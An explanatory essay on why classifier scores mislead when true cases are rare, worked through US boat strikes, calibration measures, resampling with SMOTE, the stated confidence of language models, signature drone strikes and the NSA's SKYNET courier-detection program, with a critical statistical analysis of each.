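Since September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats it accuses of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. According to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), the attack on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed. Another followed on 5 December, and CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reports at least 248 deaths in total.

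The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress, describes how the military chooses which boats to strike and does not mention AI. General Francis Donovan, who heads US Southern Command, testified that the choice depends on what a boat is doing and whether the people aboard belong to a designated terrorist organisation. Each strike is therefore based on a judgement that a particular boat is a true case, and the reliability of that judgement depends partly on a base rate.

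Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the strikes, proposed a base rate when he said that about a quarter of the boats the Coast Guard boards have no drugs. Putterman (2025), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches*, traced the claim to a Coast Guard report for the 2024 fiscal year. Crews "disrupted" drug runs in 91 of 125 interdictions, or 73 per cent, which leaves 27 per cent without drugs. The success rate was 59 per cent in 2021, 64 per cent in 2022 and 69 per cent in 2023. If the 2024 rate applied to the first 73 boats struck, about 20 of them had no drugs on board. At the 2021 rate, it would be about 30.

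The Coast Guard doesn't board boats at random, so the 73 per cent is not the base rate for boats at sea. According to the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, a joint task force uses ships, aircraft and intelligence to detect smuggling, then passes the boat to the Coast Guard or another law enforcement body. The figure is closer to the precision of an earlier alarm, so combining it with further intelligence risks counting the same evidence twice. The 73 per cent corresponds to odds of 91 to 34, or about 2.7 to 1. Suppose the military has further intelligence on a boat that is ten times as probable for a smuggler as for anyone else. The odds rise to 27 to 1, a 96 per cent chance of drugs. But if that intelligence is of the same kind that led the Coast Guard to its 125 boats, the 73 per cent already includes it and the chance does not rise at all. Southern Command said that "confirmed intelligence"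 lay behind the strike of 30 November, but that doesn't show which case applies. Some overlap is plausible, because the task force that finds boats for the Coast Guard also reports to Southern Command, though it works separately from the one in charge of the strikes.

Experts whom Putterman consulted doubted that the figure applies directly to the boats the military struck. Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug policy at Carnegie Mellon University, said that people deciding whether to fire may demand much more certainty than people deciding whether to board. If the military does apply a stricter standard, the boats it strikes would be more likely to be smuggling than those the Coast Guard boards. Caulkins also asked what counts as a disruption when a crew throws its cargo overboard before the Coast Guard arrives. If such cases count as failures, some of the 34 boats were smuggling. The records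 don't resolve this. Fox News reported that a watchdog found no seizure results in 58 per cent of the Coast Guard's counter-drug case files from 2021 to 2023.

Other differences could make the strikes less reliable than the boardings. Experts cited by the Lead Inspector General say traffickers have adopted other methods, including land routes and container ships. If smugglers give up small boats and fishermen do not, the base rate of smuggling among small boats falls, and intelligence of the same quality leads to more mistakes. Coast Guard drug seizures fell by 36 per cent in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year compared with a year earlier, but this is weak evidence of a change in traffic because the service also had fewer ships in the area.

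The Coast Guard also measures something different from Donovan's test, which requires members of a designated organisation on board. A boat can carry drugs without meeting that test. A correct judgement about a boat also does not necessarily apply to everyone on board. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reported that a senior official admitted one strike may have killed victims of human trafficking.

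A strike usually destroys the evidence that would show whether it was justified. By the end of June 2026, the Coast Guard had searched for survivors after ten strikes. It found one living person and two bodies in one of those searches, and nobody in the other nine. The most useful evidence would come from boats that met the military's criteria for a strike but were boarded instead. The Coast Guard carried out 25 drug interdictions between April and June 2026, while the military struck at least 19 boats. Records of which boarded boats had met the strike criteria, and how many of those carried no drugs, would give an error rate for the right reference class. The next best evidence would come from comparing the intelligence file written on each boat before the strike with the identities of the dead.

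Southern Command told the Lead Inspector General that it could not provide a releasable account of all its strikes and interdictions. The Center Square reported that the command also withholds its measures of the operation's effectiveness. *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America* (Finley, 2026) described a review of whether the military followed its established targeting process. A second review will examine how well Southern Command handles surveillance and intelligence. Officers can follow every step of a targeting process and still be wrong about a boat, so neither review will produce an error rate unless investigators also find out what the boats were carrying.

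## Calibration and why it fails among the highest scores

Nobody needs to multiply odds by hand if a classifier's score is already the probability that a case is true. The score is such a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. Let Y be 1 for a true case and 0 for any other case, and let S be the score. Calibration requires that

P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p, for every score p.

This is pointwise calibration, which requires scores and outcomes to agree at every score. Average calibration is weaker and requires only that the mean score equal the base rate. One of the 82 measures Lane reviews tests for average calibration by dividing the sum of the scores, which is the expected number of true cases, by the actual number. A result of 1 means the scores are right on average.

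Scores that are calibrated on average can still be badly wrong at the top. Suppose a classifier screens the million people of the running example, 100 of whom are true cases. It gives 0.95 to 100 people, 5 of whom are true cases, and about 0.000005 to everyone else. The scores add up to 95 + 5 = 100, the number of true cases, so the classifier is calibrated on average, even though only 5 per cent of the people it scores at 0.95 are true cases.

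A reliability diagram shows which scores are too high or too low. The analyst sorts people into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and plots the share of true cases in each bin against the bin's mean score. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and a point below it means that the scores in that bin are too high. In a search for rare cases, nearly everyone falls into the lowest bin. The highest bins may hold only a handful of people each, so their points can be far from the diagonal by chance.

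The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of all cases in the bin) × |share of true cases in the bin − mean score in the bin|

### A calibrated classifier seldom gives a high score

Calibrated scores add up to the number of true cases. The running example has 100 true cases among a million people, so at most 105 people can score 0.95 or above. Reaching 105 would require almost everyone else to score zero, so the classifier would have to find nearly every true case and rarely make a mistake.

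The classifier with a likelihood ratio of 99 falls far short of that. If it reports only an alarm or no alarm, the calibrated score for everyone it flags is its precision, about 0.01. A classifier with finer evidence could give higher scores, but if its strongest evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, its top calibrated score is 0.09. A good classifier can give scores this low, and a long list of people scored at 0.95 is a reason to doubt the calibration.

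Calibration does not guarantee discrimination, which is the ability to give true cases higher scores than other people. A classifier that gives all million people a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, but it cannot separate true cases from the rest. Scores can also lose their calibration without losing any discrimination. Replacing every score with its square root makes calibrated scores miscalibrated, since 0.01 becomes 0.1, but keeps the cases in the same order. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

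The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, reflects both qualities, but it needs a point of comparison. A perfect Brier score is zero, so the classifier that gives everyone 0.0001 looks excellent with a Brier score of 0.0001.

### How an average hides the highest scores

Now suppose that a classifier gives scores of about 0.95 to 200 of the million people, and only 10 of them are true cases. Everyone else's score is low and perfectly calibrated. The 200 people make up 0.0002 of the population, and the gap between their scores and their actual rate of true cases is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The ECE is therefore 0.0002 × 0.90 = 0.00018. A buyer who reads "calibration error 0.00018" will think the scores are almost perfect, although the highest ones are 19 times the actual rate of true cases.

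The ECE weights each bin by its number of cases, so the tiny fraction of cases that anyone acts on has little effect on it. Lane also notes that if many cases score 0.001 and the true rate among them is 0.01, the ECE is small even though the scores are too low by a factor of ten.

Putting equal numbers of people in each bin does not help here. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied programs that assign codes to medical notes and topics to news stories, where most labels do not apply to most texts. They found that many bins were nearly empty when the bins had equal widths, and that all the positive predictions fell into one very wide bin when the bins had equal counts. To fix this, they bin the predictions above and below 0.5 separately and give every bin the same weight.

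The table applies several measures to the 200 people and the rest of the million.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins of equal width | 0.00018 |
| ECE, ten bins with equal numbers of people | 0.00018 |
| Largest gap in any bin, equal width | 0.90 |
| Largest gap in any bin, equal numbers | 0.0018 |
| Expected true cases divided by actual ones | 2.8 |
| Measure proposed by Henning and colleagues | 0.45 |
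| ECE of the 200 highest scores alone | 0.90 |

The Brier score also reveals the problem, but only when compared with a baseline. It is at least 0.00017, which is worse than the 0.0001 from assigning everyone the base rate.

None of these measures is reliable by itself. The largest gap depends on where the bin edges fall, and a bin whose only member is an innocent person scored at 0.95 has a gap of 0.95 by bad luck. Henning and colleagues' measure splits cases at 0.5, but a calibrated classifier of rare events may never score that high. If it doesn't, their method reverts to ordinary equal-count bins, although they allow analysts to split at the threshold actually in use. The simplest check is to compare the mean score of the cases that raised an alarm with the share of them that proved true, leaving out the other 999,800 people.

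### Training on balanced data

The main mechanical cause of inflated scores is how developers prepare the training data. When true cases are rare, a program trained to minimise its overall error can keep that error very low by never raising an alarm. To prevent this, developers often change the mix of examples until half are true cases. They can discard most of the other cases (undersampling), repeat the true cases (oversampling), or create artificial true cases. SMOTE, the best-known method for creating them, takes a true case and one of the true cases most similar to it, then places an artificial case at a random point between the two.

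A classifier that learns from such data learns the wrong base rate. Its scores may be accurate for a world in which every second person is a true case. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how large the error is. In the training data,

odds from the model = training odds × likelihood ratio

and in the population that the classifier will search,

true odds = population odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the same in both lines as long as the developer changed only the number of cases of each kind, and not what each kind looks like. Dividing one line by the other removes it:

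true odds = odds from the model × (population odds / training odds)

Elkan published this correction in 2001 and Saerens and colleagues did so in 2002. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, writes it for probabilities. If p is the model's score, t the share of true cases in training and b the base rate in the population, the corrected score is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × s), where r = b / t and s = (1 − b) / (1 − t).

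A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If half the training cases were true, the training odds were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 19. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the true odds are 19 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.19 per cent. A sound model trained on balanced data may therefore show the operator "95 per cent" when the real chance is about one in five hundred.

| Score from a model trained half and half | Corrected for 1 true case in 10,000 |
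|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 0.19% |
| 99% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 50% |
| 99.9995% | 95% |

All the differences that matter to the operator lie between scores of 99% and 100%. A screen that rounds scores to whole percentages shows "100" both for a person with a 1 in 10 chance of being a true case and for a person who is almost certainly one.

### Card fraud as a worked case

In 2015 Dal Pozzolo and three co-authors worked out the correction for undersampling, and card payments show how it operates. At the European fraud rate of about 1.5 payments in 10,000, a bank that handles a million payments has 150 frauds and 999,850 honest payments. A developer keeps all the frauds and a random 150 of the honest payments. Each honest payment thus had a chance of 150 in 999,850, or 0.00015, of staying in the data. Calling this chance k,

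true odds = k × odds from the model.

A payment that scores 0.95 has model odds of 19 to 1, so its true odds are 19 × 0.00015, or a 0.28 per cent chance of fraud. If the developer had kept ten honest payments for every fraud, k would be 0.0015 and the same score would mean a 2.8 per cent chance. A score of 0.95 can therefore mean very different chances of fraud at two banks whose developers discarded different amounts of data, and nobody can tell this from the score alone.

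The correction never changes the order of the payments, so a bank that blocks the thousand highest scores each day will block the same thousand with or without it. The correction matters when the bank uses the score as a probability. On a payment of €200, a 95 per cent chance of fraud means an expected loss of €190, and blocking the payment looks clearly right. At the corrected probability of 0.28 per cent, the expected loss is about 57 cents, which may well be less than the cost of refusing an honest customer.

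### What the experiments show

Studies that compare balanced with unbalanced training agree that balancing inflates the scores, and disagree mostly about how much this matters. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of SMOTE, summarises the longest run of evidence, which comes from medicine. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed in 2022 that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome. The models did not rank patients any better. They did catch more of the true cases, but moving the threshold had the same effect without changing the probabilities.

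Larger studies followed. In 2024, Yang and colleagues built and externally tested 1,566 prediction models on four health databases. They found that random over- and undersampling led to overestimated risks, generally without raising the AUC. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) used ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients and found that SMOTE and random resampling did not systematically improve discrimination and consistently made calibration worse.

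Most people who develop these methods have not checked calibration. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies from the SMOTE literature and found that none reported a calibration measure. They chose influential papers rather than a random sample, so the finding describes leading work on SMOTE, not all use of it. But more than 34,000 publications cite the original SMOTE paper, and researchers who use the method are likely to consult the influential studies.

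The damage went unnoticed because of how the studies measured performance. The 71 studies most often used the G-mean, the square root of the product of sensitivity and the share of other cases correctly left unflagged. It does not include precision, so it can rise when a classifier catches more true cases even if it also raises many more false alarms. In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling across 106 datasets and six types of classifier, making 636 comparisons. SMOTE improved the G-mean in 531 of them and the AUC in about half, but worsened the Brier score in 470.

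Balancing the data can still help a weak classifier rank cases. In a 2019 benchmark by Kovács covering 104 datasets, oversampling raised the average AUC of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, from 0.857 to 0.900. In later comparisons, stronger methods such as random forests gained little or nothing in ranking. A developer who balances the data to improve a weak classifier will need to correct its scores afterwards.

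Liu measured how the damage that resampling does to calibration grows as true cases become rarer. The experiments used two methods that combine many decision trees, on five public datasets with ratios of other cases to true cases ranging from about 2-to-1 to 70-to-1. Averaged across the datasets and methods, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On the 70-to-1 dataset, undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395.

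Liu attributes most of that last jump to the small training set, since undersampling left only about 50 cases. Liu's evidence is a second model, trained on a random sample of the same size, whose ECE was 0.397. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a small training set from that of a wrong base rate. The wrong base rate would be enough to explain the result. A model that had learned only that half the cases in its balanced data are true would give everyone 0.5, and where 1.4 per cent are true its ECE would be 0.49.

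When true cases are rare, even a small ECE can be large relative to the base rate. Liu calls SMOTE's effect on calibration small because the ECE rose by only 0.009 on average across the five datasets. On the 70-to-1 dataset, however, it rose from 0.008 to 0.019. That is higher than the base rate of 0.014, which is also the ECE of a model that gives every case a score of zero. The ratio in the running example is 10,000 to 1, far outside the range Liu tested.

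A second source of inflated scores is overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training cases. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why this affects the rare class more. When a model has nearly as many features as training cases, it can usually find a boundary that perfectly separates true from false cases in the training data. It does this by shifting the scores of cases that would otherwise fall on the wrong side. Shifting the few true cases has little effect on the overall fit, so the distortion falls mainly on them. In one simulation with 10,000 cases, 4,000 features and 15 per cent true cases, the fit had pushed the training scores of more than half of the true cases to the edge of the boundary. The scores of new true cases are not shifted in this way, and the model misses many of them.

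In further simulations by Lyu and colleagues, calibration worsened and the predicted probabilities became more inflated as true cases became rarer. Overfitting probably accounts for only part of that inflation, because they had first shifted the boundary to give both kinds of case the same error rate, which has much the same effect as balancing the data. The simulated data were just two overlapping clouds of points, but Lyu and colleagues saw the same distortion of training scores in genetic, image and text data.

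Scores can also be too low. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) tested a model called TabPFN-2.5 on data in which half the cases were true, after giving it examples in which as few as 5 per cent were. The model's scores for the rare class were too low, and the error grew as that class became rarer in the examples. With balanced examples, the model was well calibrated. The odds formula predicts scores that are too low when the population odds exceed the training odds. Scores are distorted when the base rate in use differs from the base rate in training, and imbalance alone does not cause this.

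### When recalibration works

The prior correction needs no new data, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the base rate is known, at least roughly. A score of 0.95 is corrected to 0.02 per cent if the base rate is 1 in 100,000, and to 1.9 per cent if it is 1 in 1,000.

The correction's other assumption is that balancing did not change what each kind of case looks like. Random undersampling meets this assumption, apart from the effects of a smaller sample, but SMOTE violates it by adding artificial cases between the real ones. When Liu applied the correction to models trained with SMOTE, the average ECE did not improve, going from 0.090 to 0.096.

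Alternatively, the developer can recalibrate the scores using cases with known outcomes, set aside at the base rate found in real use. The developer fits a curve to these cases that converts the old scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, while isotonic regression fits a step-shaped curve that never goes down. In Liu's tests, each method cut the average ECE of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to about 0.02, with almost no loss in ranking performance. But Intharah and colleagues report that in 2025 simulations by Carriero and colleagues, recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration.

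High scores for rare events are hard to calibrate because few true cases have high scores. Liu's most imbalanced dataset had only 34 true cases, and splitting the data for testing and recalibration left about eight to fit the curve. The expected calibration error (ECE) still fell to 0.006 or less. But nearly all the cases in that dataset have low scores, so a low ECE does not show that the few high scores are well calibrated.

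Both calibration methods fail when very few cases have high scores. Isotonic regression gives the highest scores a probability equal to the share of true cases among the highest-scoring cases set aside for calibration. If there were only two such cases and both happened to be true, every later case that scores as high will get 100 per cent. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, but the many low scores mainly determine its shape at the top, and there is no guarantee that it is right there. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that recalibration methods in general minimise an error summed over all the cases set aside, so they do not ensure that the scores for each class match that class's true performance.

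A card issuer can realistically recalibrate its scores because it learns within weeks or months which payments customers dispute, and it collects frauds by the thousand. An agency with a dozen confirmed cases cannot fit a calibration curve at the highest scores. It may still be able to show that a score is wrong, which takes much less data than showing that it is right. If 200 people scored 0.95 and investigators confirmed 10 of them, the true share is probably between 2 and 9 per cent, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap from 95 per cent.

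### When conditions change

Recalibration also assumes that future cases will resemble those used to fit the curve. A US Air Force test made public in 2021 is the standard example of what can go wrong when they don't. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson describes an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile from a sensor at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

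The test is weak evidence about any particular rate, because Simpson did not give the number of images or say whether the 25 per cent was a share of alarms or of all decisions. It still illustrates the mechanism clearly enough. Confidence of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and a success rate of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3, so the odds were too high by a factor of 27. A wrong base rate could produce such a factor, but Simpson blamed the training data, and a new sensor and angle change what a missile looks like. The likelihood ratios learned from the old images then no longer apply, and the prior correction cannot help because it leaves those ratios unchanged.

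The program's confidence also did not fall when the images became unfamiliar. A model computes its score from patterns it has learned, and an unfamiliar image can still closely resemble one of them. Military testers could have found the error only by checking the scores against outcomes from the new conditions, and they have few pictures of foreign missiles. Simpson added that the result was no reason for the Air Force to give up on such programs.

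Calibration can also fail gradually as people adapt. If fraudsters learn which payments a bank blocks and change their habits, last year's calibration curve will give their payments scores that are too low and give honest customers who still fit the old pattern scores that are too high.

### Confidence that language models state

The first problem with a language model's confidence score is knowing which probability it refers to. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) distinguishes confidence in the chosen answer from the probability that a case belongs to the class sought. A model that answers "not fraud, 99 per cent sure" has given a fraud score of 1 per cent. If 1 case in 10,000 is true, a model could answer "no" to every case with 99.99 per cent confidence and be perfectly calibrated about its answers without finding a single true case. A system that records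 only confidence in the answer would rank the most confident "no" answers alongside the most confident "yes" answers.

Calibration differs from model to model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured it on ConfidenceBench using the Brier score. Lower is better, and a blind guesser who always states 25 per cent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The weakest model's confidence scores clustered either near 25 per cent or between 80 and 100. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Michael and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length give more finely graded confidence.

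Small models, which organisations often run on their own computers to keep data private, do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Recalibration cannot fix this, because it can replace a score of 99 with the correct average rate but must give the same new value to all of the thousands of cases that scored 99.

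A model's stated confidence in a rare event must also account for the base rate. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are newer than GPT-4 but now old. The models read that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then were told that one of the two had performed surgery and estimated again. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. Each model completed this task 420 times.

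The second estimates were close to what Bayes' theorem gives for the models' own figures. But in 99 to 100 per cent of trials the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. That makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the answer is 100 per cent whatever the base rate. This hardly matters in the hospital story, because nurses almost never operate, but it would be disastrous in the running example. If a model puts the chance that an innocent person shows a pattern of behaviour at zero, it will give a probability of guilt of 100 per cent for everyone who shows the pattern, no matter how many of them are innocent.

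The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. When Claude estimated the frequency of surgery first, it gave 100 per cent in all 210 sessions. When that question came last, its median answer was 95 per cent. The five-point difference matters because 100 per cent leaves no room for error. People showed a smaller effect of the same kind.

The hospital story involves two people, one of whom is certainly the doctor, so it does not test a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The experiments of Henning and colleagues come closer, because many of the labels in their medical and news collections are rare. Language models without training on the task were less accurate than smaller models trained for it. Showing the language models similar labelled texts improved both their accuracy and their calibration considerably, but they still fell short of the specialised models. Henning and colleagues describe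 the calibration of language models on such tasks as an open problem.

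## Behavioural signatures learned from a handful of known cases

An intelligence agency looking for unidentified terrorists may know of fewer than ten true cases. That is far too few to calibrate a score, so the agency can only look for other people who behave the same way. A signature is a pattern of behaviour that the agency takes as a sign that an unidentified person is a true case. A signature strike is an attack on people of unknown identity because their behaviour fits such a pattern. The US military also relies partly on behaviour when it decides whether to strike a suspected drug boat.

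### How signature strikes began

Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* dates signature strikes to early 2008, when George W. Bush's administration stopped requiring American drone operators in Pakistan to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before firing. They could now attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders, as long as the risk to civilians seemed low. That summer Bush loosened the rule again, to what one official described as a "reasonable man" standard. Barack Obama objected when he first heard of signature strikes, but he let them continue in Pakistan and in April 2012 authorised them in Yemen.

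The US government did not publish its signatures. *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen as*, from ProPublica, collected examples that officials, mostly anonymous, had given to reporters. These vary widely in strength. One was a compound where unknown people were assembling a car bomb. Hardly any innocent person does that, so the likelihood ratio is very high. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, described the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". If one person in six is a man of that age, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 6. In the running example, a ratio of 6 would raise a person's chance of being a true case from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Officials said that the strikes followed days of drone surveillance and also drew on other sources.

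Many signatures fall between these extremes. HuffPost's *Drone 'Signature Strike' Witness Responds To Obama Speech* describes an apparent signature strike in March 2011 on men who had met in the Pakistani town of Datta Khel and had told the local military about the meeting. From the air, a meeting of villagers can look much like a meeting of militants.

### How seven strangers can produce a perfect signature

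Suppose an analyst picks seven people at random from a phone network and measures 80 features of each, such as calls per day or the number of phone masts used. For each feature, the analyst notes the lowest and highest of the seven values. On average, that range covers three-quarters of the population. All seven people fit a signature that requires someone to fall inside all 80 ranges. If the features were unrelated, only about 1 in 10 billion other people would fit it (0.75 to the power of 80). The signature would therefore separate the seven from almost everyone else, even though they were picked at random and have nothing in common.

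Real features overlap. People who travel more, for example, also use more masts. If the 80 features carry only as much information as 20 unrelated ones, the signature fits about 0.3 per cent of the population, which still looks like a low false positive rate. The usual way to detect this overfitting is to build the signature from six of the people and see whether it also fits the seventh. With seven strangers and 20 unrelated features, the signature would fit the seventh person only about once in 800 attempts.

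More examples reduce overfitting, but they don't help when innocent people share the behaviour. A trader who buys goods in Lahore and sells them in Peshawar may make the same journeys as a courier, stay the same number of nights and change SIM cards as often. If a signature fits 40 couriers and 20,000 traders, studying more couriers will give a more exact description of their journeys but will not separate the two groups.

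Labels can also be wrong. The New York Times reported in 2012, as quoted by Zenko, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Suppose a strike kills two militants, six other men of military age and two children. The record would list eight of the ten dead as combatants, a precision of 80 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent. If analysts train the next signature on that record, three-quarters of its "true cases" will be men who were merely near a militant.

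This way of counting reverses the rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* contrasts that rule with the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which at the time denied that customary law includes this presumption.

### The SKYNET experiment

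The best-documented attempt to learn a signature from a few cases is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program revealed in documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides from June of that year, describes a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The team started with a handful of known couriers' phones and looked for others that "behave similarly".

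The team measured 80 features of how each phone moved and made calls. It had seven known examples of courier phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. For each of the seven pairs in turn, it trained a classifier to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones, then checked how the pair it had left out scored. For comparison it used 100,000 phones chosen at random, and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

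The simplest classifier averaged the known couriers' features and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. At the threshold that caught half of the held-out couriers, it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the random phones. The team then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The forest cut the false positive rate to 0.18 per cent.

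To get more training cases, the team searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones reduced the false positive rate to 0.008 per cent. The table shows the results NSA reported and the number of false alarms each rate would produce among the roughly 55 million phones in the full search. "Tasked" phones are those the agency had already selected for surveillance.

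| Classifier | False positive rate when half the couriers are missed | False alarms among 55 million phones | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Average of known couriers, all features | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

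Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, gave 99,000 for the higher rate and 15,000 for the lower one. They applied the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population, but the program scored only 55 million phones, which gives 4,400.

Precision depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knew. If the test rates held for the full search, it would have been:

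| Couriers among 55 million phones | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 5,500 (1 in 10,000) | 3% | 38% |

At the running example's base rate, even the best result gives a precision far below 95 per cent. George Danezis, a computer scientist then at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that fewer innocent people would be at risk if the agency applied the classifier only to a group with a higher base rate, such as people within two phone contacts of a suspect. If 1 in 100 of that group were couriers, the classifier with a 0.18 per cent false positive rate would have a precision of about 74 per cent. But a suspect's relatives and colleagues often make similar journeys to the suspect, so the false positive rate among them is probably higher than among random Pakistanis. There is a hint of this problem in the slides,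 where the simplest classifier did much worse than in earlier experiments once the team compared couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan that had not left the region.

### What seven couriers can establish

The classifier did learn something. If its scores had been random, the chance that three or more of the seven held-out pairs would land in the top 0.18 per cent was about 1 in 5 million. But each pair was a phone number and a SIM card, and several pairs may have belonged to one man. In that case, the classifier may only have recognised a person whose other phone was in its training data.

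The false positive rate of 0.18 per cent is much less certain than it looks. The threshold is meant to catch about half of only seven known couriers, so it depends on the one or two near the middle of the ranking. About 180 of the 100,000 random phones scored above it. With seven different couriers, the middle one might have ranked far higher or lower.

The threshold that would catch half of all couriers has a 98 per cent chance of lying between the highest and lowest scores of seven randomly chosen couriers. No narrower range between two of the seven scores reaches 95 per cent. The team also reported that the mean of 1 divided by each held-out courier's rank was 1/9.9, so at least one courier must have ranked ninth or better, with no more than eight random phones above it. The couriers that the classifier missed had more than 180 random phones above them. The false positive rate at the threshold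 that catches half of all couriers could therefore be anywhere from below 0.01 per cent to well above 0.18 per cent. Among 55 million phones, that is anything from fewer than 5,000 false alarms to more than 99,000.

Sensitivity is just as uncertain. If the classifier caught three of the seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10 to 82 per cent, and if it caught four, from 18 to 90 per cent. Both intervals are valid only if the seven were a random sample of couriers, but they were the ones the agency had already found, and they may have been more careless or more alike than the rest.

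Other features of the test bias the estimates in both directions. The team compared at least six combinations of classifier and features on the same seven pairs, and the best result of several attempts tends to look better than it is. The team also assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person, which could make the classifier look worse than it is. If 1 person in 10,000 were a courier, about 10 of the 100,000 random phones would belong to couriers. The classifier would catch about five of them, and the team would count those five among its false alarms, which totalled only eight at the reported rate of 0.008 per cent.

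### Phones that were already under suspicion

After scoring the 55 million phones, the team found that 21 of the top 500 were already tasked, and took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". Six of the top 100 were tasked, 46 times as many as expected by chance.

Luck cannot explain the six matches, but they measure only agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions. The chance figures imply that roughly 1 phone in 800 was tasked, or about 70,000 if that share held across all 55 million. Few of those phones can have belonged to confirmed couriers, because the team had only seven pairs to train on.

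The test was also circular. The extra training phones came from intelligence reports, and the team kept those whose travel looked interesting. A classifier trained on them learns what analysts find suspicious, so its highest scores will tend to include phones that analysts have already chosen. Some of the six may have been training phones, since the slides do not show that those were removed before the count. Before the team added the phones from the reports, only one of the top 100 was tasked. The team called that a sevenfold improvement over random selection, but 100 phones picked at random would include at least one tasked phone about one time in eight.

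The six would be better evidence if the agency had put them under surveillance for a reason unrelated to travel and calls, such as an informant's report. The other 94 could have been undiscovered couriers or ordinary travellers, and the agency could have found out only by investigating each one.

### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide about him lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) reports that Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

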